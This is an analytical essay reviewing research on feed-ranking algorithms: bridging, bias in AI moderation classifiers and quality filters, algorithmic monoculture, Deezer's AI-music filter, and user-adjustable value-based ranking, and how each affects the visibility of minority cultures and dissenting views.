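An online summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, gives more modest figures. Compared with the engagement-based feed, the new feed cut partisan, moral and emotional content by about 6–7%. It improved people's sense of what others on the network found acceptable, but did not significantly change how much hostility they perceived between the parties. The summary also describes the method differently. It lists a filter for toxicity and a boost for constructive dialogue, while Brady, in Kellogg Insight, describes an algorithm that makes no decisions about content. If the summary is right, some of the benefit may have come from judging posts rather than from evening out users' influence.

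Limiting the share of attention that a few accounts receive is closer to improving overall spread than to bridging. Under such a limit, a singer who performs in a small language would not need outsiders' approval to keep their reach, but a prolific political dissident might lose some.

### A small group beside two large ones

Critics worry that bridging hides minority and dissenting culture. Suppose a platform has two large groups, each with 45% of users, and a small group with the remaining 10%. The table shows what percentage of each group approves of each of three items.

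| Item | First large group | Second large group | Small group | Lowest rate, large groups only | Lowest rate, all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 95 | 20 | 20 |

A ranks first if only the large groups count, but B ranks first if all three groups do. The winner therefore depends on which groups are chosen before voting begins.

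Among all users, 64% approve of A, 54% of B and 27.5% of C. Bridging between only the two large groups ranks the items in the same order as this popularity vote. It protects each large group from being outvoted by the other, but does nothing for the small group. Including the small group in the bridging moves A from first place to last and puts B, which 90% of the small group likes, first. The small group gains from this, but C, the item its members like most, never ranks first. C might be a song in their own language that hardly anyone else understands, and if the platform shows everyone only the top-ranked item, nobody will hear it.

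Community Notes has no list of groups from which one could be left off, but it can still fail to account for a small group because it places everyone on a single line of viewpoints. Suppose the first large group is at +1, the second at −1, and the small group at 0. Without the general terms and the penalties, the model gives each item a score equal to its overall approval rate, so A wins again. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second line but kept only one, partly because the second only reduced prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. A line that mattered only to a tenth of raters would barely improve average accuracy, however important it was to them.

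The original system also excluded some raters from the final calculation. It kept only people whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict on a note at least 66% of the time and who met a requirement about the notes they had written themselves. Together, these rules removed about half of all raters. They were meant to keep out very low-quality contributors, but someone from a small group who regularly disagreed with both large groups could also fail the 66% test.

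The Prosocial Ranking Challenge involved similar choices. Diverse Approval considered only an average Republican and an average Democrat, so it matches the version of the example in which A wins. From mid-November 2024 it also filtered out city and state politics to concentrate on posts of national interest. Challenging Stereotypes filtered out posts that a language model judged too specialised for broad interest, as well as strongly partisan ones. Such filters could easily remove a post about a tribal council election, even if it was the most important news of the week for the people it concerned.

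Counting every small group would not help C, because the large groups' 20% approval would still keep its score low. Each added group can lower an item's score but can't raise it, so the items that still score well are those that no group much dislikes. A rule that chooses a whole set of items could include C alongside B, and a 2026 study compares bridging with proportional rules of this kind.

Bridging can disadvantage dissenting views even when no small group is involved. An argument that only 15% of people on each side accept scores 15%, whether it is foolish or ahead of its time. Bridging may also mislead people about what others think. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. A bridging algorithm reduced partisan, moral and emotional posts, but it also led people to underestimate how common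 some of that content was. Someone who never sees an opinion in such a feed could conclude that almost nobody holds it.

### Constructive conflict

Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to help opponents understand and respect one another while still disagreeing, and is "not about eliminating conflict or creating homogeneity". For example, people may discover that the other side's values are closer to their own than they had thought, without changing any of their own beliefs.

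In the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, for example, Israeli Jewish participants had said they would not accept the other side justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When the Israeli and Palestinian organisers reviewed the results, there was strong concern that this would prevent anyone from explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that people could describe the attack's causes but that calling it morally right would remain unacceptable. This gave people a way to keep discussing a subject they disagreed about.

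The experiments give the designers' reply some support. The algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced hostility a little, but the researchers did not include participants' policy views among the outcomes, so the results don't show whether opinions converged. In the Bluesky experiment, exploratory tests detected no change in how extreme people's views on issues were. Feeds can apparently become somewhat less hostile without producing agreement. But Ovadya and Thorburn's reply is mainly about people's beliefs, while the objection is also about which works people can find. None of these experiments measured whether minority or dissenting works stayed visible, and B still ranks above C whatever the designers intend.

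The case for requiring approval from both sides is strongest when people need to accept the same thing, such as a correction or a joint demand. Peng and Grimmelmann's argument depends on a note having to persuade people who believe a false claim. A Kyrgyz lullaby doesn't have to persuade Russian speakers of anything, so their indifference is no reason to rank it low for Kyrgyz children. Diverse Approval replaced only posts about political and social issues, so it did not affect most entertainment. If a platform used bridging only for such posts, the harm to other kinds of culture would probably be small. If it ranked the whole feed by each item's lowest approval rate among the groups, people who love C would have trouble finding it.

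## Whose values the AI raters and filters apply

Most value-based ranking on large platforms relies on software to judge posts, as Diverse Approval did. An AI rater is a classifier or language model that labels posts as, for example, hateful, informative or low-quality. If its labels are less accurate for some groups or for speakers of some dialects or languages, those people's work can lose its audience even when everyone agrees on the value the platform is trying to promote.

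### Ranking down and filtering out

When a rater undervalues an item, a platform may rank it lower or remove it. Suppose a rater scores every song in one dialect ten points too low on a 100-point scale. If the platform only ranks songs, one that deserves 95 gets 85, so it loses some listeners but still ranks ahead of most others. If the platform removes everything below 50, that song stays, but every song in the dialect that deserves between 50 and 60 disappears. The filter mainly harms ordinary work, including the early work of people who might later have made something better.

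Some measures fall between ranking and filtering. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) mentions age barriers, warnings, temporary holds and leaving an item on the site without recommending it to anyone. A large enough demotion also works much like a filter, since few people scroll far enough to see the item.

Developers of language models also filter their training text, and some of those models are later used as raters. If the filters remove most of the text in a dialect, the rater will have been trained on little of it.

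### Training data and the meaning of quality

A classifier trained on labelled examples usually scores each item between 0 and 1, and the platform acts when the score passes a threshold. A high score from a quality classifier often means only that the text resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia.

Filtering for quality in this sense differs from filtering for harm. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality classifier that removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that harm filters had flagged, so it was more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an unflagged one.

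By 2019 researchers had documented that toxicity detectors were biased against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language appeared in 12 collections of training text. It made up 0.007% of documents in one widely used collection, and only 0.18% even in a lightly filtered one. They also ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as part of their standard of quality, so judging texts against formal writing does not always produce this bias.

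However, software had chosen the African American texts, keeping those it rated at least 80% likely to be in African American Language. When native speakers checked texts from another collection that the same software had rated that highly, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which there is good reason to filter out. The same doubt applies to the figures for an older method, a list of banned words. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the list removed 37% of the documents classified as African American Language from one collection, but only about 8% of all documents. It also removed many offensive texts, as its designers intended.

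### Definitions

A language model can judge posts using a written policy instead of labelled examples. Google's ShieldGemma reads a policy and a post and judges whether the post breaks the policy. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" rather than "No".

A rater can misapply even a good definition. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 uses a public standard that defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. A Black writer who uses a racial slur affectionately to a friend does neither. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether nine systems could tell such reclaimed uses from hostile ones. They used 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed.

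Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's majority verdict by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Across all the posts, the systems' kappa scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They did worst on the slur against Black people, for which nearly every score was negative. One system, WildGuard, flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur as harmful.

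The test was harsh in some respects. The Allen Institute for AI designed WildGuard to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The community members also had to assume that each writer belonged to the group, but systems that receive only the text of a post don't have this information. A human moderator with no information about the writer would make some of the same mistakes.

When the researchers explained reclaimed and hostile use in the instructions, four systems became better at identifying reclaimed posts and two became worse. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the policy. The average probability of a violation that the model assigned then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for hostile ones. Chance and Chang see this as general leniency rather than better judgment. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that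 the model made some distinction between the two, but the change would also let more hostile posts through.

### Annotators

The people who label an AI rater's examples or check its results set the standard it applies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for training text and three guardrails, which are models that screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. It compared how often each system flagged sentences mentioning different groups, using English web sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged.

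| Sentences that mention | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |

Llama-Guard also flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions. The sentences' topics may partly explain these gaps. A list of sexual words matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences, while one hate speech classifier flagged only 0.4% of them, so many probably came from sexual content. A stricter test changes only the name of the group in a sentence. Hartmann and colleagues included such a test in their audit of commercial moderation services and conclude that the services often treat a word such as "black" as a sign of hate.

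Two linguistics students checked 500 of the sentences for Stranisci and colleagues. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so their usual error rate is probably lower. The students' judgments also show how hard it is to settle on a standard. They marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 fairly similar ones because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

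Even annotators chosen from the community concerned may disagree with each other. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text (κ = 0.62), but their agreement on whether it reinforced a stereotype was no better than chance (κ = −0.02).

### Thresholds

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. The table shows error rates for four of them on two sets of text, one of long, openly hateful or harmless comments and the other of mostly machine-written sentences in which the hatred is implied. (OpenAI's published error rates on the second set do not match its published accuracy.)

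| Service | Long comments: harmless text flagged | Long comments: hate missed | Implied hate: harmless text flagged | Implied hate: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Hartmann and colleagues kept only comments on which all the annotators agreed, and Amazon's service classified 92% of the long ones correctly. This is good evidence that a classifier can match human judgment on clear cases, but little evidence of how well it would do on disputed comments.

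Some of the errors depend on where the threshold is set. Perspective scored a random sentence of implied hate higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, but it still missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences because they scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also silence more harmless speech. The balance between missed hate and wrongly flagged speech can also be very different for a particular group. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 test sentences about Jewish people as toxic when only 200 were, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

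A single threshold is especially risky across languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that detection performance varied substantially between languages, and that full automation would either remove much harmless speech or miss much of the hate in every language. To catch half the hateful tweets, a platform would have to act on the top-scoring 3.2% of all tweets. Even in the top 0.5%, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. Because a small difference in average score becomes a larger difference in the share of posts above a high threshold, a rater that is slightly harsher on one language could remove far more posts in that language.

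### Disagreement over which values a post expresses

Value-based ranking also needs labels for good qualities, and people disagree about these even more. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from real X feeds for 19 values, including caring, tradition and humility. After training and a short test, each person rated 30 posts on a scale from 0 to 6. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All of its raters saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

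The researchers compared how two raters ordered the 19 values for the same post. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
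| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement. If two people each see a single value in a post but choose different ones, they agree on 17 of the 19 ratings, yet the correlation is −0.05. The measure also leaves out posts in which a rater sees no values. But some of the disagreement is real. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A platform that hires different annotators will therefore get different labels, even if they all follow the instructions carefully.

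The trained model is the best evidence that AI can label values. It agreed with people better than they agreed with one another, and about as well as the average of eight or more raters did. In the simpler task of deciding whether a value was present at all, the labels that Kolluri and colleagues used were 81.2% accurate.

But a model that predicts the average will do well by this standard even if it is always wrong about a minority. Suppose 80 of 100 raters think a video about arranging a cousin's marriage expresses caring, and the other 20 think it expresses control. A model that always answers "caring" agrees with 80 of them, more than a randomly chosen rater would. If the platform then promotes videos labelled caring, all 100 people will see more of them, including the 20 who disagree with the label. The adjusted model reduces this problem by using each person's answers to 25 questions.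 The adjustment changed the labels for humility most, followed by caring and dependability, which were also the values people disagreed about most.

### Asking one model to speak for many cultures

A platform could try to solve this by telling a language model to judge each post as a Nigerian or a Brazilian would. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested whether models can represent that much variety. They gave five copies of a model different national identities (Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand) and asked each copy 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The distance between two copies was

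D = √(sum of (xₖ − yₖ)²) / √(sum of Δₖ²)

where xₖ and yₖ are their answers to question k, and Δₖ is the largest difference that the question allows. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100. It would be 0 if all five gave the same answers.

The most common answers of real people in the five countries scored 44.07 for diversity, while the 18 models scored between 20.44 and 36.12. Some of the models' diversity was random, since their answers varied when the researchers repeated the questions. Using a different model for each country raised the best score by only 1.65 points. When copies of a model saw one another's answers before answering again, diversity fell by an average of 1.27 points.

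A model can make the countries too similar and still do well on the usual test, which compares each copy with its own country. Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two measures (a correlation of −0.12). The copies of Grok 3, for example, were fairly close to their countries' answers but unusually close to one another. This can happen if each copy errs slightly toward the others.

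The human score used for comparison may overstate how much countries differ, because it compares only each country's most common answers. If 51% of people in one country say yes and 51% in another say no, those answers are opposites, although the two populations are nearly identical. The score also ignores variety within each country, and the study covers survey answers rather than ratings of songs or posts. Still, the study gives platforms good reason to check a model's imitation of a culture against judgments from people who belong to it.

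### When many platforms use the same rater

A biased rater does less damage if creators can find an audience elsewhere. Suppose five platforms each wrongly exclude 6% of creators. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five exclude a given creator is 0.06⁵, or less than one in a million. If all five use the same rater, the chance is 6%, because they all make the same mistakes.

Independent raters and a shared rater produce the same average number of wrongful exclusions, 300 for every 1,000 creators. Independent raters spread these across about 266 people, most of whom are excluded from only one platform, while a shared rater excludes only 60 people, but from all five platforms.

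Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) argued that it carries risks even when nothing unexpected happens. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that it makes exclusion from everything more likely. Using several AI models instead of one may not help much, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in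 forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

Shared training data is a likely cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made bad outcomes fall on the same people, while sharing a model had mixed effects. Suppose that in the example above, 4 percentage points of each platform's 6% come from gaps in training text shared by all five models. All five platforms would then exclude the same 4% or so of creators, even if each used a model from a different company.

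Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all employers used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% would get none, compared with 0.3% if the 20 rankings were independent. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but still many more than independent rankings would. Some of that 20% were probably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the figure is not an error rate.

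Online publishers have shared a rater for years. Perspective, owned by Google's parent company, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its customers included the New York Times and Vox Media. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close after 31 December 2026. Its remaining customers need a replacement at about the same time. If most choose the same one, its mistakes will spread quickly, but if they choose different ones, posts may be treated less consistently. Chance and Chang found such large differences between systems that they think what happens to a post containing reclaimed language depends more on the supplier than on the platform's stated policy.

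### Deezer and AI-generated music

The French music streaming service Deezer has a filter that may protect the variety of human-made music. Since 2025 it has detected and labelled fully AI-generated tracks and kept them out of its recommendations. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), it had excluded more than 42 million tracks by October 2026. Listeners can still search for these tracks, but before the end of the year Deezer plans to add a switch that hides them from search too.

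There is a strong practical case for the filter. Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day by October, and Wendel reports that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in an interview reproduced in Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* that fraudsters upload many songs and try to get them recommended so that they can collect royalties. A score based on listeners' enjoyment might not keep such songs out. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* reports that 97% of people in a survey commissioned by Deezer could not tell AI music from human music. The survey covered 9,000 adults in eight countries (Deezer, 2025). If AI tracks competed on equal terms, their number could take attention from human musicians, including those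 in small traditions.

But the filter selects by how a track was made, which only roughly indicates whether it is fraudulent or culturally valuable. Lanternier said that using AI is fine as long as there is an artist behind the music. A poet who writes in a language with 5,000 speakers and has no musicians to work with might use AI to set the poems to music. Those songs would have an artist behind them, and they might be the only new ones in the language that year. If the detector classified them as fully AI-generated, Deezer would never recommend them, even to people who speak the language. Whether that protects culture depends on whether one values human performance or the survival of the language. In the survey, 80% of people wanted AI music clearly labelled, which doesn't mean they wanted the service to stop recommending it.

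The detector can also wrongly flag music made by people. In June 2026, Deezer received nearly 75,000 AI tracks a day, just over 44% of all deliveries, and about 95,000 other tracks. If the detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those other tracks, it would hide about 35,000 human tracks a year. Deezer has licensed its detector to other streaming services, rights organisations and distributors since January 2026 (Deezer, 2026). A wrongly flagged musician could therefore lose recommendations on several services at once, and would need a way to appeal that works for all of them.

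## Letting people choose the values that rank their own feeds

A platform can let each user decide which values move posts up or down, instead of choosing one standard for everyone. If users want different things, their feeds should then vary more from person to person.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives a philosophical reason for offering this choice. Brown argues that being authentic partly means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but also wants not to want it, and Brown argues that clicks and viewing times reveal little about this second kind of desire. A recommender records the same twelve seconds on a video whether the person enjoys such videos, thinks they are a waste of time, or looked away to answer a spouse. Brown cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and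 still had them in the final weeks, without being rewarded for it. This is a good reason to ask people what they want, but it doesn't show how to ask them.

### Alexandria's 78 values

Alexandria, the library of 78 values that Kolluri and colleagues drew from six published frameworks, runs as a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed. The table shows how many values from each framework were left after each step. (The first column adds up to 146, one more than the total given in the paper's text.)

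| Framework | Original values | After filtering | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's survey of personal values | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Hofstede's dimensions of national culture | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Values for recommender systems | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Values of Reddit communities | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Ways of contributing on Weibo, a Chinese social network | 28 | 24 | 23 |

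Two researchers filtered the values separately and then settled their differences. They dropped values that no single post can show, such as "Diversity of Content", values that didn't concern the content of posts, and values that depended mainly on personal taste. They then removed references to particular platforms from the definitions and gave the definitions to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each value. In a check on 12 values, the model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.45, while a single person's differed by 0.61. The model did worse than a single person on only two of the 12, "Restraint" and "Diversity" (here meaning respect for cultural differences).

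To merge overlapping values, the researchers labelled posts from the feeds of 100 X users and checked which values tended to appear together. When two values had a correlation of at least 0.6, they kept whichever came first in the list. They kept "Cheerful" and dropped "Happiness", for example. The order of the list can therefore affect which values remain. If B overlaps with both A and C, but A and C don't overlap with each other, putting A first leaves A and C, while putting B first leaves only B. Also, values that usually appear together on X may be quite separate in another country's songs or films.

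When a user opens X, the extension collects about 70 posts from their usual feed and sorts them by a weighted sum of each post's ratings, using weights the user has set. This takes five to ten seconds.

In interviews, 12 people tried one of the six frameworks and then the full library, and 10 preferred the library. They all used the library second, when they already knew how the extension worked, which may have contributed to their preference. Many had no particular values in mind at the start and discovered some by trying the controls. One person noticed "obedient", thought of videos promoting traditional wifely roles, and decided against it.

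The larger test involved 257 people, who each used the extension for ten minutes. Only 44 of them had the full library of 78 values, and the others had a single framework. On average, people with the full library set weights for about half of the values, and 14 of the 44 set one for even the least popular value. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that people need a large library, though a paid ten-minute trial probably encourages more experimenting than ordinary use would. For some of the values, the table shows how many people raised or lowered them.

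| Value | Raised it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, informativeness | 32 | 7 |
| Cheerful | 22 | 2 |
| Care, compassion, empathy | 19 | 6 |
| Diversity | 13 | 11 |
| Tradition, history | 12 | 13 |
| Collectivism | 15 | 19 |
| A world at peace | 17 | 18 |

Whatever weight a fixed value model gave to tradition, it would go against the wishes of at least a quarter of these people. They agreed much more about cheerfulness, so individual choice would push most feeds in the same direction. Letting people choose their own values may therefore make feeds vary more from person to person on some values while reducing the overall spread on others. The study didn't measure either effect.

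The 18 people who lowered the weight of "A world at peace" may have wanted fewer posts about war, since they are unlikely to oppose peace. If so, the weights partly reflect which topics people want to avoid.

### Nineteen values with opposites

Alexandria treats its values as a plain list. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges them in a circle with similar values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. These are the same values that Epstein and colleagues asked people to look for in posts. They form four groups. Self-transcendence (such as caring and tolerance) is opposite self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), and openness to change is opposite conservation (which includes tradition and security).

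GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 for each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. As in Alexandria, a post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary users. Jeanne gives a weight of 1 to self-transcendence values and −1 to self-enhancement values, Jeff does the reverse, and both leave all other values at 0. The table applies their weights to four invented posts.

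| Post | Ratings | Jeanne's score | Jeff's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse thanks a colleague for covering a shift | Caring 6 | 6 | −6 |
| The founder of a charity celebrates a record year | Caring 4, achievement 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A joke about a cat | Pleasure 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone announces a promotion | Achievement 5 | −5 | 5 |

The nurse's post comes first for Jeanne and last for Jeff. If each of them read only the top 20 of the same 200 posts, they might see none of the same ones. The charity founder's post expresses something each of them cares about, but it ends up in the middle of both feeds. A bridging system might have ranked it higher.

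A rating of 0 also covers both posts unrelated to a value and posts that oppose it. A post about football and a post mocking religious customs would both get 0 for tradition, so someone who gives tradition a high weight cannot rank the mocking post below the football post.

### Whether people recognised their own settings

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's X feed and made two lists of 20, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that the person held strongly. Participants said which list contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of 564 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They did much better with caring (89.7%) than with freedom of action (62.0%), perhaps because X's ranking already favours posts about personal freedom and novelty.

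In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and others all 19. Overall, participants recognised their own feed in 63.4% of comparisons. Those who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more. Among people who had changed more than one, the number of sliders made little difference.

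These results show that the sliders have a noticeable effect, but people can recognise a feed without enjoying it or wanting to keep it. All the participants in both experiments lived in the United States, as in the larger Alexandria study. Each used the system in a single session, so nobody yet knows whether people would still want the same weights after a month.

### How the chosen feeds differed from X's

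Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked more closely at 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. The average rank correlation between these feeds and X's order was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. About 53% of pairs of posts were therefore in the same order in both. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That is a strong conclusion from this figure, because a random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero. X had also chosen all the posts, so its ranking had already shaped both feeds.

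To measure how prominent each value was, the researchers added up its ratings over the 20 posts, giving less weight to posts further down, so that the third post counted half as much as the first. A value that every post expressed as strongly as possible would score 42.4. In X's own feeds, the most prominent values were hedonism (pleasure), at 8.86, and stimulation (novelty), at 7.13. Values focused on the individual averaged 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values focused on society.

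In the feeds people designed, self-transcendence values rose by an average of 4.47 and openness to change by 3.83, while conservation rose by 1.31 and self-enhancement by 1.27. On the original 0 to 6 scale, self-transcendence rose by about 0.6 per post and conservation by about 0.2.

The gap may exist partly because people wanted more kindness and less tradition. Their slider settings did reflect their personal values to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.39 between the settings and their questionnaire answers. The Alexandria results also support this explanation, since far more people raised care than lowered it, while people split evenly on tradition. But the first Schwartz experiment casts doubt on whether wishes explain the whole gap. The five values that belong only to conservation supplied 131 of its 564 comparisons, and the five that belong only to self-transcendence supplied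 144, so conservation values were nearly as common among people's strongest values. Most of those 131 concerned security, however, and only 17 concerned tradition. People may also hold a value strongly without wanting to read about it.

The mix of available posts could produce a similar gap. Suppose a user gives caring and tradition the same weight, but the available posts include 30 that strongly express caring and only three that strongly express tradition. If all 33 get the same score, about ten times as many posts expressing caring as tradition will reach the top 20. X had already selected these posts for engagement, so works that few people click on were probably scarce. This would disadvantage small cultures, because the sliders would help least with the kinds of work that are hardest to find.

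The labels may also contribute. GPT-4o might detect kindness in a post but miss the tradition in a recipe or a hymn, and the researchers warn that its labels may favour Western values. A slider for a value that the model often misses will have little effect.

All three explanations probably play some part. Comparing people's average slider settings with the values in the full pool of posts would help separate what people want from what is available, and new labels from people of several cultures would test the model's ratings. Without these checks, the gap between 4.47 and 1.31 is poor evidence of how much more people want one group of values than the other.

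### Bubbles that people build for themselves

Both research teams worry that people will use the controls to shut out whatever they disagree with. Kolluri and colleagues call the result a "values-based filter bubble" and note that values correlate with political views. A conservative who gives tradition more weight and a liberal who gives equality more weight could end up seeing less of each other's politics, though neither asked for that. Feeds would differ more from person to person, but each would show a narrower range of views.

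Kolluri and colleagues reply that engagement-based ranking already creates bubbles and gives users no explicit way out. Someone tired of a one-sided feed could use the same sliders to widen it. A feed can also favour a few values and still show many cultures. Someone who turns up the tradition slider might see Ukrainian embroidery, Japanese tea ceremonies and Yoruba drumming, if the available content includes them and the model recognises them.

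Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far people can mute a value. A platform could measure how common each value is in every user's feed, then let people change a value's share of their own feed only within certain percentiles of that distribution. Suppose caring makes up at least 5% of the feed for 90% of users. With a limit at the tenth percentile, a user who set caring to −1 could not reduce it below 5%. The researchers have not tested this. They suggest setting the bounds democratically, and also mention using bridging to bring in posts that express opposing values.

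The percentile rule works less well for small cultures. If most feeds contain almost nothing that expresses a value, the lower limit for that value will be close to zero and will protect nothing. If only 3% of users want a lot of a certain value, even the ninetieth percentile will be very low, and an upper limit set there would keep those users from seeing what they asked for. A lower limit alone would prevent complete muting, and a platform could base it on what people post instead of on what other users see.

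Brown raises a different worry, that people with more control might miss recommendations that teach them about themselves but that they would never have requested. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". This might not have happened if she had had to ask for everything she saw. Brown thinks better controls can reduce the risk, for example by telling users that they often engage with content popular in a certain community and asking whether they want more.

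Such a message would have to give the real reason the system chose the posts. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, but the system chose the posts because of where she lives.

### Custom feeds and the power of defaults

Controls can't change much if people don't use them. Brown acknowledges that Stray and colleagues found many users don't see the value of the controls they already have, but replies that this finding concerns small tools, such as a button for seeing fewer posts like the current one, and may not apply to more ambitious controls.

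Bluesky offers the best test so far. Since 2023, anyone has been able to build and share a feed there, so users can pick a ready-made feed instead of setting weights themselves. The platform now has more than 100,000 custom feeds and over 45 million registered users (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, 2026). Far fewer people are active: the mobile app had 10.4 million monthly users in June, down 27.2% in a year (The Desk, *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints*, 2026).

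People also have fewer values to choose from than the number of feeds suggests. Most custom feeds simply collect posts that contain certain keywords, and a fairly small group of people runs them. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 of these creators and two developers of feed-building tools. The creators work unpaid, often pay for servers themselves, and get much less information about how people use their feeds than Bluesky has about its own. A keyword feed can still be very useful to a small culture. For example, a feed that collects posts with a Welsh hashtag will show them to anyone who subscribes, regardless of how a value model would score them.

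*Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for one custom feed, which shows academics the posts about research papers from accounts they follow. Between March and September 2025, about 1,029 people used it on an average day, or roughly 0.1% of Bluesky's daily users. About half of the people who tried it more than a few times stopped after the first week, but the rest used it only slightly less after 16 weeks than in their second week. A good custom feed can therefore keep a loyal audience, but this one serves a narrow profession, and its users had to find it, mostly by word of mouth.

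Large platforms continue to put their own feeds first. eMarketer's *Threads launches custom feeds, seeking boost amid Bluesky gains* reports that Meta's Threads lets users pin up to 128 custom feeds, but "For You" remains the default. Even Bluesky, which promotes "algorithmic choice", made improving its own Discover feed a priority for 2026, according to Çelebi (2026).

Defaults matter even when people are actively choosing. Alexandria shows new users five values before any others, and all five were among the eight that people used most. One of the five was "Collectivism", which 34 of the 44 people raised or lowered, though probably few of them would have looked for it in a list of 78 values.

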